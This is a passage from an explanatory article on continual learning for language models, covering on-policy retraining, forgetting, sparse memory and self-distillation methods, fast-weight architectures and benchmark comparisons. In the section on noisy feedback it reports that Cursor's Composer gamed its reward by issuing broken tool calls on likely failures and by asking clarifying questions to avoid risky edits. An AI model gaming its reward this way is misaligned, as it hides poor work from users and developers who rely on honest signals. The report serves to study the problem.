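Who produced the text also matters. Training is on-policy if the model learns from its own recent attempts, and off-policy if it learns from attempts by a person, another model or a much older version of itself. A model that trains only on an engineer's solutions never practises recovering from its own mistakes.

The developer must then decide which weights to change. This could mean all of them, only those in a separate adapter, or a small selection inside the model. A commenter on Knoche's essay suggests training a removable adapter on carefully selected experience, which would leave the model's original abilities intact underneath, but isn't sure how well this would work.

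Before release, the pipeline compares the new checkpoint with the current one on a fixed set of tests. The tests should cover old abilities as well as the new ability, and the pipeline can't detect damage in areas they don't cover. If the results are good, the servers switch to the new weights, and the updated model generates the next batch of trajectories.

Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, runs a loop like this on its own coding model, Composer. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current checkpoint and turns users' responses into rewards. It uses these to update all of the model's weights, then runs test suites, including its own CursorBench, and deploys the new checkpoint if it finds no significant regression. A full cycle takes about five hours,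 so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day and keep training almost fully on-policy. It prefers real users to simulated ones because users are much harder to simulate than computers.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and latency fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are modest, but they come from people doing real work. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many cycles produced them, or how much Composer's performance fell on anything else.

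It may not matter much to Cursor if its model gets worse at other tasks. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview on the investor Sequoia Capital's site, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that the company cares only about software engineering inside Cursor and wants to devote all of the model's capacity to it. A company with that aim can let its model lose a good deal of knowledge about history or poetry, but the developer of a general assistant can't. Cursor also still releases new models in the ordinary way. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both build on the open-weights model Kimi K2.5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

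The updates also train Composer toward what Cursor's users want on average. It would still need a note about a particular company's database, as would the hypothetical monthly model trained on Claude Code sessions.

### How new training damages old abilities

A neural network uses many of the same weights for different purposes, so a change that improves one ability can disturb another. Let L_old(θ) be the model's error on the things it could already do, and L_new(θ) its error on the new data. One step of training, with step size η, is

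θ′ = θ − η ∇L_new(θ)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which lists how fast the error rises as each weight increases. To a first approximation, the step changes the old error by

L_old(θ′) − L_old(θ) ≈ −η ∇L_old(θ) · ∇L_new(θ)

The old error also falls when the two gradients point in similar directions, but it rises when they oppose each other. The update rule uses only the new error, so nothing in it counteracts that rise. If the original training left ∇L_old near zero, a single step may do little harm, but many steps in one direction can move the weights out of the region where the old error was low.

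Fine-tuning can make a network worse at an old task even when it could learn the new task without doing so. Suppose a network has two weights, w and v, and its error is (w − 1)² on the old task and (w + v − 3)² on the new one. Before fine-tuning, w is 1 and v is 0, so the old error is zero. The new error has the same gradient for both weights, so training raises them equally until w is 2 and v is 1. The new error is now zero, but the old error has risen from 0 to 1. Training v alone would have ended with v at 2 and both errors at zero.

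The traditional remedy is replay, mixing old data into the new training so that L_old counts again. In the example, training on both errors together would push w back to 1. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, object that the amount of data to replay keeps growing as a model gains experience. Current models also go through many rounds of training before release, each with its own data and purpose, so it is hard to decide what to replay.

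Another remedy is to prefer solutions near the starting point. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning when both did about equally well on a new task, and found that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities significantly better. They measured how far each method had moved the model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ:

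KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

The sum runs over the possible outputs v. The amount of forgetting depended on the divergence between the tuned and original models on the new task. Many models can solve that task, and on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original because it trains on outputs the model already produces. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards the demonstrations, even if they are very different from those outputs.

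### Changing a few hundred memory slots

Lin and colleagues follow the logic of training v alone. They use a memory layer, a large table of trainable vectors from which the model looks up a few entries for each token. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, a table with a million entries replaces part of one of the 22 layers. For each token, the model reads 32 entries in each of four parallel lookups.

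Training every slot the model reads would still cause forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore borrow TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words that are frequent in one document but rare elsewhere. They score slot i as

[c(i) / Σ c(j)] × log [(|B| + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

where c(i) is the number of times the model reads slot i on the new data, the sum runs over all slots, |B| is the number of background batches of ordinary pretraining text, and n(i) is the number of those batches in which the model reads slot i. A slot scores highly if the new fact uses it often and ordinary text rarely does. The method trains only the highest-scoring slots, 500 at a time in the main test, and freezes everything else.

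In that test, Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions, then fell by 89 per cent with full fine-tuning, 71 per cent with LoRA and 11 per cent with sparse memory fine-tuning. All three methods learned the new facts about equally well, scoring above 0.7 out of 1 with the optimiser that suited each best.

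Training more gently didn't fix full fine-tuning. With a simpler optimiser and a small step size, the model kept a score of 0.14 on NaturalQuestions, but its score on the new facts stayed at 0.36 at each of the three lowest step sizes. With a step size large enough to reach 0.65 on the new facts, its NaturalQuestions score fell to 0.01. LoRA showed a similar trade-off.

The model was very small by current standards, and the tests covered facts, which a search through saved text could supply. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this, but they chose facts as a first step and hope the method will extend to skills such as coding, where it is unclear what a retrieval system should look up. Their model also had its memory layer from the start, unlike most released models. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have already finished pretraining, and again finds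 rapid learning with minimal forgetting. In its tests, full fine-tuning learned little and badly damaged performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The codebase assistant could plausibly store the database lesson in a few hundred slots. But its engineers' taste in module design would have to influence decisions throughout a program, and nobody has shown that a few hundred slots can have such a broad effect.

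### Using the model as its own teacher

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) can train all of a model's weights, but tries to keep the changes small. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The student receives only the task x. The teacher receives the same task plus a demonstration c of a good answer. The student writes its own attempt y, and at each token the method compares the probabilities that the two roles assign to the next word. Training moves the student towards the teacher by reducing

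KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c) )

where π gives the probabilities of possible outputs. (In practice the researchers got better results with the two arguments swapped.) The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. After training, the student should behave as if it had seen the demonstration, without needing it in the context window.

If an engineer splits a module the assistant had left in one piece, supervised fine-tuning would train the assistant to copy the engineer's code token by token. With SDFT, the assistant writes its own version, and a copy of the assistant that has the engineer's code in its context marks where it would have written something different. This makes the training on-policy without requiring a score.

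The approach depends on the teacher being both good and close to the original model. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen-2.5-7B solved 42 per cent of the problems alone and all of them when the prompt included an expert's response. Having that response makes a perfect score less impressive, so Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues also read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces, and found valid reasoning in every one. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning.

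In the main test of forgetting, one model was trained on three skills in turn. With SDFT, it learned each skill while keeping the others, and its unrelated abilities held up. With supervised fine-tuning, performance on each skill dropped once training on the next began. The published curves use a relative scale, where 0 is the original model's accuracy and 1 is the best that either method reached. Three skills is a short sequence for a system meant to learn for years.

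*Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds little difference between self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning on a single task. That fits poorly with the higher accuracy on new tasks that Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues report, but it doesn't contradict the advantage in retention. An error term in the analysis reflects a trade-off between accuracy on one task and retention of earlier knowledge.

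A long sequence raises a further problem, which Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *iSDFT*, explain. Let P⁽ⁿ⁾ be the model after n updates. Even if every update is small, so that

KL(P⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ ‖ P⁽ⁿ⁾) ≤ ε for every n

the final model can still end up far from P⁽⁰⁾. In the terms of this reference, a loop that limits each update has not thereby made the total update bounded.

Their method adds two controls. The first replaces the teacher with a target Q partway between the student P and the teacher T:

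Q(v) ∝ P(v)^(1−λ) × T(v)^λ

When λ is 1, this is ordinary SDFT. If the student gives one of two possible words a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.9, a λ of one half sets the target at 0.5. The developer specifies how much of the teacher's information the target should contain, and the program solves for λ at each token. The second control is a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the original model, which discourages accumulated drift but doesn't set a hard limit on it.

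Khamis and colleagues tested four models on two tasks each. Their method learned more than SDFT in seven of the eight cases and matched it in the other. In tests of older abilities, 73 per cent of scores stayed within half a point of the original model's, compared with 52 per cent for the strongest competing method. Some scores outside that range may have improved. However, these results came after training on a single speciality, and a deployed assistant would be trained repeatedly.

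Self-distillation has a limitation that bears on Byrnes's argument. The teacher differs from the student only in having extra text in its context, so one round can teach the student only what the model could already do with that text. If a model can't make sense of a textbook on a new science, a copy with the textbook in its context can't teach the student much of that science. A later round would start from updated weights and might get further, but the three-skill test doesn't show this kind of cumulative learning.

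### Learning from a user's replies

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar technique to live conversations. The system trains the model behind OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on a user's own computer. After each response, a second model reads what happened next, such as a reply or an error message, and scores the response as good, bad or neutral. If the reply contains a correction, the second model also condenses it into a short hint. A copy of the agent that is given the hint then acts as the teacher. The training objective adds the score to the teacher's guidance, because nearly every reply can be used to score a response but only some contain a correction. The servers keep answering users while training runs separately.

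To test this, Wang and colleagues had a language model simulate three users whose tasks came from GSM8K. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-generated, which meant avoiding bold text and numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens. A teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" Each user opened a session without mentioning these preferences. The researchers counted the sessions until the agent's first response was right three times in a row. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the table compares training with two systems that store written memories, Mem0 and Cognee.

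| Method | Sessions needed, three users sharing one agent | Sessions needed, separate agent for each user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Training was clearly faster only when the users shared a model. With separate models, it was no faster than memory on average, and it was slower for the student, taking 19.2 sessions compared with 13.4 for Mem0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three preferences are related, so training for one user helps with the others. That may not hold for users who want opposite things. The larger Qwen3-32B didn't help, taking 12.5 sessions in the shared setting.

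All three preferences would fit in a single line of notes. A memory system that takes about 15 sessions to act on "no bold text" is a weak baseline. The experiment therefore shows that a loop can learn from ordinary replies, but not that text is a poor place to store such lessons. Wang and colleagues do point out that memories take up context in every later session, while trained weights don't. Their main experiments measure how fast the agent learned the preferences but not whether it got worse at anything else, so it is unknown how much it forgot.

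### Noisy feedback, long tasks and small samples

User feedback is an unreliable guide to quality. An engineer may keep bad code because a deadline is near, or complain about a correct answer. Jackson and colleagues call Cursor's objective noisy and need large batches to make progress on it. Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the scoring. At first Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid penalties by issuing broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, Composer started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the scoring didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less often and changed the reward.

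Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to catch, because they complain when the work doesn't get done. That was true of the editing problem, which showed up in a metric Cursor was already tracking. But a user who is pleased with a plausible wrong answer won't complain. Whether repeated training on such rewards also changes a model's values is a separate question about the alignment risks of changing weights.

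Longer tasks make it harder to tell which actions deserve the credit. Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work alone for several hours before the user judges the finished result. Those judgments will be clearer but fewer, and each will cover hundreds of actions. If the assistant spends a day restructuring the billing module and the tests fail that evening, the failure doesn't show which decision caused it.

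Wang and colleagues address this by having a judge model score every step as well as the outcome. In a test with software tools, accuracy was 0.25 with rewards for both the steps and the outcome, and 0.19 with rewards for the outcome alone. The difference was smaller on tasks in a graphical interface (0.33 against 0.31). The method needs extra computing for the judge, and it works only if the judge can recognise a good step before the outcome is known. Greenblatt thinks models lack this kind of reliable self-assessment. The tasks were also short, with at most 30 steps in the graphical interface. Nobody knows what the judge should reward for research in a field that doesn't exist yet.

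The shortage of data is most severe for a single customer, for whom learning on the job matters most. Cursor uses billions of tokens in each five-hour cycle. The assistant in HunterJay's example did 10 tasks a day at 500,000 tokens each. At 5 million tokens a day, it would need 200 days to produce a billion. A company with 200 such assistants could produce that many in a day, but only by pooling the work of teams that may have different habits. Lin and colleagues showed that a model can learn a fact from one batch of paraphrases, which helps with the database. It's less clear how to paraphrase a preference that engineers reveal only through hundreds of small corrections.

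A commenter on Knoche's essay thinks the shortage begins before deployment. Developers train models on books, documents and code, which rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving over a long period. Models therefore get little practice at learning from experience, whichever weights the developer later allows to change. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but has not yet published results. The data for each version would be more relevant but much scarcer.

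## The view that the two routes will merge

Few people who favour one route rule out the other. Letta expects developers to eventually distil some text memories into weights. Subramani, Arike and co-authors expect a mixture, because different ways of updating a system will suit different kinds of learning. In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, the introduction to their series, they see a strong case that some learning will need weight updates, since current models cope badly with many interrelated ideas in the context window. They aren't confident about which mechanisms are most promising.

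They also describe how a single lesson could move from one store to another. Suppose the codebase assistant keeps breaking the invoicing code because it edits functions before checking what else uses them. After several failures, it works out the cause in its chain of thought, tries a different order of work and succeeds. It saves this reasoning and retrieves it for the next few similar tasks. Meanwhile, repeated training gradually builds the habit into the weights, until the assistant checks first without looking anything up and no longer needs the note.

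Some researchers argue that the distinction between the two routes is partly a matter of how we describe them, because a transformer with a text in its context already behaves as if its weights had changed.

### When context acts like a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove a precise version of this in *Learning without training*. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer that gathers information from earlier tokens and a small feedforward network that processes the result. Let W be the first weight matrix in that network. For one token of the user's request, which the paper calls the query, let a be the attention layer's output without the context and Δa the change that the context makes to it. With the context, the block computes W(a + Δa).

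The block would compute the same thing if someone removed the context and added this matrix to W:

ΔW = (W Δa) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries, which must not be zero. Multiplying ΔW by a gives WΔa, which is what the context contributed, so (W + ΔW)a = W(a + Δa). ΔW has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. Many other matrices would give the same result for this query, but ΔW changes W the least.

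For example, let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and let a = (1, 0) and Δa = (0, 2). With the context, the result is (1, 2). With rows separated by semicolons, the formula gives

ΔW = [0 0; 2 0]
W + ΔW = [1 0; 2 1]
(W + ΔW)a = (1, 2)

So the changed matrix produces the same output with no context at all.

This simple formula covers one block. Dherin and colleagues extend it to a full stack. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the version with the context and the version with changed weights agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) separately extends the original result to every position in the text and to later blocks.

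But ΔW is different for every query. Suppose the next token has a = (0, 1), and the context changes it by (3, 0). The correct result is (3, 1), but the first query's matrix gives (0, 1), as if there were no context. The computer never calculates or stores these matrices, and their effects disappear with the context. The assistant would still lose the database lesson overnight, even though the lesson acted like a weight change while it was in the context.

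The result is also too general to show that a model can learn as much from context as from training, because it holds for any prompt and even for a network with random weights. Dherin and colleagues do offer some evidence about learning itself. When they gave a trained transformer a series of solved regression problems, the implied weight changes reduced its error much as fine-tuning on those problems did, and pointed in similar directions. Byrnes could accept this, since his doubt is about reproducing millions of weight updates, not a few.

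Someone could try to turn the context into one permanent change. In the example, the matrix [1 3; 2 1] gives the right answer to both queries. It also sends (1, 1) to (4, 3), which is correct only if the context happens to change that query by (3, 2). With enough queries, a single matrix usually has to compromise. Dherin and colleagues calculate the best compromise over K sample queries by choosing the matrix D that minimises

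Σ ‖D aₖ − ΔWₖ aₖ‖²

They call the result a "thought patch". When they raised K from 1 to 100 in a one-layer transformer, the patch's error on new queries came close to its error on the samples. A developer can save D and delete the context, so the thought patch stores what the context taught in a way that ΔW doesn't. But the patch is only approximate, and nobody has shown that it works for a language model given a manual.

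### Memory that changes while the model reads

Other designs have real weights, called fast weights, that change as the model processes input. Google's Titans keeps its memory in a small network of these weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a variant that takes the input in segments. For each segment, the model retrieves relevant information from the memory network and places it before the segment as extra tokens. Ordinary attention then works on the segment and these tokens together.

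The model also updates the memory. It computes a key k and a value v from the new input, and the memory network tries to predict v from k. A large error means the input was surprising. If M stands for both the memory network and its weights, the update is roughly

S ← βS − η ∇‖M(k) − v‖²
M ← (1 − α)M + S

The second term in the first line makes the update larger when the prediction was worse. The number β carries over part of the previous update, so a surprising passage also affects how the model stores what comes just after it. The number α makes old memories fade. Before release, the developer trains the whole model, including the rules for how much to store and forget, so that these small updates help it later.

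If the assistant reads in a log that the billing tests need a local database, the first mention should produce a large update and the twentieth almost none. After fine-tuning, Titans scored above 90 per cent with inputs of 1 million tokens on BABILong, a test of combining facts scattered through a long text.

End-to-end test-time training updates some of the model's own weights instead of using a separate memory network. The model trains these weights to predict the next token of whatever it is reading. Attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens, but earlier text can still affect the output through the updated weights. "End-to-end" means that the developer chooses starting weights that predict well after the model has updated them on the text, rather than immediately. A commenter on Knoche's essay calls this essentially meta-learned fine-tuning, meaning fine-tuning by a model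 that has been prepared for it.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) classifies test-time training as in-context learning, even though it changes the model's weights, because what the model has learned does not persist once the context is gone. The paper describes any model as a set of learning processes that run at different rates. It treats even pretraining as in-context learning, with the whole training corpus as the context. In these terms, a transformer has only two rates after release. Attention adapts to every token, while the feedforward weights never change.

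Their own architecture, Hope, adds rates in between. It replaces the feedforward network with a chain of blocks, and block i updates its weights θᵢ only once every Cᵢ tokens:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − Σ η ∇L(θᵢ; x)

The sum runs over the tokens x since the last update. Suppose three blocks update every 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. On a day when the assistant processes 5 million tokens, they update 5,000, 500 and 50 times. If work on the login page makes the fastest block lose information about the billing tests, a slower block may still contain it. Behrouz and colleagues argue that the lost knowledge can then return to the fast block, because training connects the blocks' starting weights. Hope also replaces attention with a version of Titans that changes its own rules for storing information as it reads.

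How long a lesson lasts depends on how the developer arranges the blocks. In the fully nested version, each block returns to a learned starting state when its context ends. The lesson is then lost unless someone has saved the changed weights or the model has already passed the lesson to a slower block.

The experiment most relevant to current models uses a variant called Hope-Attention, which keeps ordinary attention and changes only the feedforward part. The researchers converted a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. They then had it learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few written sources, one after the other in context. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost its ability to translate the first language after learning the second. Each extra level of memory restored some of that ability, and with three levels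 the model translated nearly as well as when it learned only one language.

The ordinary model had this problem even though its weights were fixed. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for a simplified form of attention. In this setting, the model combines information from successive tasks, so later tasks interfere with earlier ones and the order matters. Fixed weights protect what a model knew at release, but not everything it learns afterwards. The Hope result is evidence that intermediate update rates can reduce this interference. But the test covered a sequence of only two languages, and Gabe Goodhart of IBM said Google's results do not resolve the problem of forgetting.

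### Compressing a document into vectors or an adapter

The self-distillation from the previous section trains a model to behave as if it had a demonstration in its context. Cartridges and Doc-to-LoRA have the same aim for documents, but they leave the main weights fixed and store the result outside them.

To make a Cartridge from the company's architecture manual, a developer first has a model generate many conversations about the manual, a step called self-study. The developer then creates a small set of key and value vectors, Z, and trains them to reduce

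KL( π(· | manual, x) ‖ π(· | Z, x) )

where x is a question or an unfinished answer from the conversations. When an engineer asks about the architecture, the program loads Z before the question, as it would load an ordinary KV cache. Z takes much less memory than the cache for the full manual. Cartridges therefore use the usual tool of the weights route, gradient descent, to produce something that the model reads as context.

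Running gradient descent for every new document takes time. Doc-to-LoRA avoids this with a hypernetwork, a second network that reads a document and generates the matrices A and B of a LoRA adapter for the main model in a single pass. Its developer trains the hypernetwork beforehand on many documents, so that the main model with the adapter answers as it would with the document in its context. The company can then convert a revised manual into an adapter without another round of training.

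An adapter made this way resembles a thought patch, because it replaces a context with a fixed, low-rank change to the weights. Dherin and colleagues conclude that no fixed update can reproduce a context exactly in a general transformer, so such an adapter will usually only approximate the context's effect. Both methods rely on self-distillation, so if the assistant misunderstands the manual, the Cartridge or adapter will probably preserve the misunderstanding.

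Developers can use trained vectors for skills as well as documents. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) trains a prefix, a set of vectors that precedes the input, to improve a model's reasoning. Removing the prefix restores the original model exactly, as does removing a LoRA adapter. By contrast, ordinary supervised fine-tuning on mathematics substantially lowered a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's scores on three tests of general knowledge and common sense.

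That comparison slightly overstates the advantage of prefixes, because a developer who had kept the old checkpoint could undo the fine-tuning just as exactly. The company needs to know whether the prefix interferes with other work while it is loaded, and it can't learn that from the model's scores after the prefix is removed. The practical advantage of a prefix or an adapter is that the program can load it for one task and leave it out for the next, which is hard to do with a change to the main weights.

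### Training prompts and weights together

Fast-Slow Training combines the two routes most directly. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) alternate between improving a model's prompts and improving its weights. They call the prompts "fast weights", although they are ordinary text, unlike the changing parameters in Titans.

At the start of each cycle, the current model attempts problems from the next six batches of training data. A separate model, whose weights don't change, reads the attempts along with any errors and feedback, criticises them in words and proposes changes to the prompts. The search method, GEPA, keeps several prompts that work well on different problems instead of looking for a single winner. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights for six steps while the prompts stay the same. The model makes several attempts at each problem, divided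 equally among four or eight prompts, and each attempt with reward r receives the score

A = (r − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where r̄ is the average reward for that problem, σ measures the spread of the rewards, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. After six steps, the cycle begins again with the updated model.

This division gives each route the feedback it can use best. The prompt search can use a detailed explanation of an error, which a single reward leaves out. Weight changes can produce improvements that prompt search alone did not reach.

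Tiwari and colleagues compared their method with reinforcement learning alone, mainly on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. For mathematics, they used the base version after some fine-tuning. They fitted a curve to each method's results to estimate the accuracy it was approaching.

| Task | Reinforcement learning alone, estimated ceiling (%) | Fast-Slow Training, estimated ceiling (%) | Reduction in steps to reach the best score of reinforcement learning |
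|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output of code | 43.0 | 47.4 | 3.0 times |
| Mathematics | 46.4 | 49.2 | 1.4 times |
| Checking facts across several documents | 17.3 | 25.0 | 3.0 times |

These comparisons count training steps, but a step of Fast-Slow Training takes extra computation because the prompt search also runs the model. The result about drift is probably more important for continual learning. At equal accuracy, the model's KL divergence from the base model was up to 70 per cent lower than with reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning was already the method that caused less forgetting in the comparison by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal.

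The weights need to move less because the prompt supplies part of the change that the new task requires. In the earlier example with two weights, training on the new task raised the old error, (w − 1)², from 0 to 1. If a prompt for the new task contributes u = 1, the new error is (w + v + u − 3)² instead of (w + v − 3)². Training from w = 1 and v = 0 then stops at w = 1.5 and v = 0.5, and the old error rises to only 0.25.

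In return, the system depends on its prompt. The new error was 4 before any learning. Deleting the prompt after training raises the error from 0 to 1, and so does resetting the weights while keeping the prompt. By the wipe-or-reset test, this small system has learned equally through context and weights.

Staying close to the base model also seems to help a model learn new tasks later. In one test, Tiwari and colleagues trained one version of a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning and another with Fast-Slow Training, then trained both on fact-checking with ordinary reinforcement learning. The first version fell to about 0 per cent on fact-checking within 40 steps and stayed there, while the second learned about as well as a model with no earlier training. The difference was much smaller when physics came first instead of mathematics, at 24.2 per cent against 19.9.

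In another test, a single training run switched from fact-checking to code and then to physics, with 200 steps for each. On code, reinforcement learning alone rose only from 18.5 to 21.1 per cent, while Fast-Slow Training finished at 39.8. This test is closer to what a deployed assistant faces, because its work changes from month to month. But a deployed assistant wouldn't have prepared problems, and most of the test's tasks came with an automatic check of the answer.

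Stephanie Chan, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, proposed another reason for the routes to help each other. She hypothesized that in-context learning lets a model infer more accurately which task or situation it is in, so that training can target the weight updates better. Suppose the company's billing team wants long functions and its web team wants short ones. If the assistant trains on the billing team's corrections without being able to tell the teams apart, the easiest way to reduce its error is to write longer functions everywhere. If it can infer from the context that it is doing billing work, training can teach it to write longer functions for billing without changing how it writes code for the web team.

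Chan's abstract mentions new results that test this hypothesis but gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a much simpler setting. It compares eight methods on Split-MNIST, in which a network learns to recognise handwritten digits a few at a time, and measures how much information about the current task can reach the parameters that make the prediction. Methods with no path for this information forgot a substantial amount, while those with ample capacity, such as hypernetworks that generate weights for each task, forgot nothing. However, the digit tasks are clearly separate, whereas an engineer's request may involve both billing and the website, and the assistant would have to work out which preferences apply.

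### Where each design keeps its lessons

Wiping saved context and resetting the weights would have different effects on these designs. In the table, changed weights count as part of the weights unless the system discards them at the end of a context.

| Design | What holds the lesson | Does a wipe remove it? | Does a reset remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titans and end-to-end test-time training | Weights that change during one context | Yes | Only if someone saved the changed weights as part of the model |
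| Hope | Blocks that update at different rates | Yes, for blocks that return to their starting state | Yes, for blocks that keep their changes |
| Cartridges | Saved key and value vectors | Yes | No |
| Doc-to-LoRA | An adapter | No, if someone saved the adapter | Yes |
| Fast-Slow Training | Prompts and main weights | Partly | Partly |

A vendor could change some of these answers without changing the mathematics. If it saved a Titans memory network every night and loaded it each morning, the lesson would last, and whether to call the network memory or weights would be only a choice of label. If the company's program kept only the manual and ran Doc-to-LoRA at the start of each session, wiping the manual would remove the lesson from every later session. The company can still predict what deleting a particular file will do, which matters more in practice than what the file is called.

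Even "the released file" can be ambiguous. A compressed 4-bit model stores each weight as one of 16 codes, along with a scale shared by a group of weights, so a range of exact values has the same code. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) restricts training to changes that leave every stored code and scale as it was, which firmly limits how far each weight can move. It does this because benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to that exact file. But the running model still learns, so its behaviour is no longer exactly what the reviewers tested.

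Most published experiments with these designs use models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Around the start of 2026, Knoche found that the largest Titans model had 760 million parameters and was trained on 30 billion tokens. The largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter Hope-Attention model began as an existing Llama model. Tiwari and colleagues also ran Fast-Slow Training on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B. Jeff Dean of Google has said the company could incorporate Titans into future Gemini models. As of October 2026, no leading developer appears to have said publicly that a released model uses Titans, Hope or end-to-end test-time training, though developers disclose little about their architectures.

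A simpler mixture is already in commercial use. Cursor retrains Composer on its users' work, and those users can save their own rules as text. The retraining and the rules don't need a shared architecture, and a saved rule, such as one to start the database first, can stay in place when Cursor replaces the checkpoint.

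## How well each route learns in direct comparisons

Researchers who introduce a learning method usually test it on their own tasks against a few other methods, which makes results hard to compare across papers. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests eight methods on the same sequences of tasks, mostly starting from the same small model, Qwen3-8B. The methods include both routes and some designs in between. The paper concludes that prompts alone are insufficient in most settings and that the weights often have to change, but its results only partly support this.

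### Eight methods under one protocol

The protocol divides experience into K stages. After each stage, a method may change anything it likes, such as the prompt, the weights or a set of stored vectors. The researchers then test the system on every stage, including those it has not reached. If R(i, j) is its accuracy on stage j after learning from stage i, the backward transfer is

BWT = [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)]

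where the sum runs over every stage k except the last. Suppose the codebase assistant completes 60 per cent of billing tasks just after a month of billing work, and 45 per cent after two more months on the website. Billing then contributes −15 points to the sum, and a negative total means that the system forgot. A similar measure, forward transfer, compares the system's accuracy on a stage just before it trains on it with the accuracy of the original model.

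| Method | How it learns from a stage | What it carries to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | A language model criticises the current prompt in the light of its results and proposes changes, and a search keeps the best version | A prompt |
| ACE | A language model adds, keeps or drops separate entries in a playbook of lessons, without rewriting the whole | A playbook |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Training makes the correct answers more probable | All weights |
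| SDFT | Training moves the model towards the outputs of a teacher copy of itself | All weights |
| GRPO | Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem | All weights |
| SDPO | Training makes the model prefer its higher-scoring attempts to its lower-scoring ones | All weights |
| Cartridges | Training compresses the material into key and value vectors | Nothing, since it makes new vectors from all the material so far |
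| In-Place TTT | The model updates some of its weights while it reads | A further trained checkpoint, though the temporary updates reset after each input |

Two of these methods differ from what their names suggest. In SDFT as Shenfeld and colleagues designed it, the teacher has a demonstration in its context. In this comparison, the teacher is the model from the end of the previous stage, which pulls the student back towards its earlier behaviour. SDPO is hard to classify because the paper describes it as a form of preference training and groups it with reinforcement learning, but discusses its results alongside distillation. The work it cites for SDPO is about reinforcement learning through self-distillation.

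### Three subjects in a row

In the first test, the model learned to call software tools, then to answer numerical questions about company finances, and then biology questions. Each stage had 500 examples, enough for about 16 updates to the weights.

GEPA raised performance on the finance questions by almost 40 per cent during that stage, then lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage. ACE rose and fell in the same way but was slightly more stable. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels, though SDPO finished above its starting level on finance and biology. Cartridges and In-Place TTT mostly stayed flat or got worse.

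According to the abstract, prompt-based methods learn each new stage quickly but degrade on later tasks. However, some of GEPA's loss may come from the scoring, because each subject requires a different answer format and a correct answer in the wrong format scores zero. If the search rewrites the prompt for biology, the model may put a correct finance answer in the biology format.

The protocol also allows GEPA only one prompt at a time. A company could save the finance prompt in a file and load it for finance work, and the earlier performance should return because GEPA doesn't change the weights. The test therefore shows that earlier learning is lost when a search keeps rewriting a single prompt, which is a much weaker finding than showing that written memory in general loses what was learned.

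### Facts that change

The second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. At each of three stages, the methods learned from 500 changed facts or from the articles containing them. The researchers then tested them on 50 changed facts and 50 unchanged ones, such as Jibra'il Dallal's place of death. Scores run from 0 to 1.

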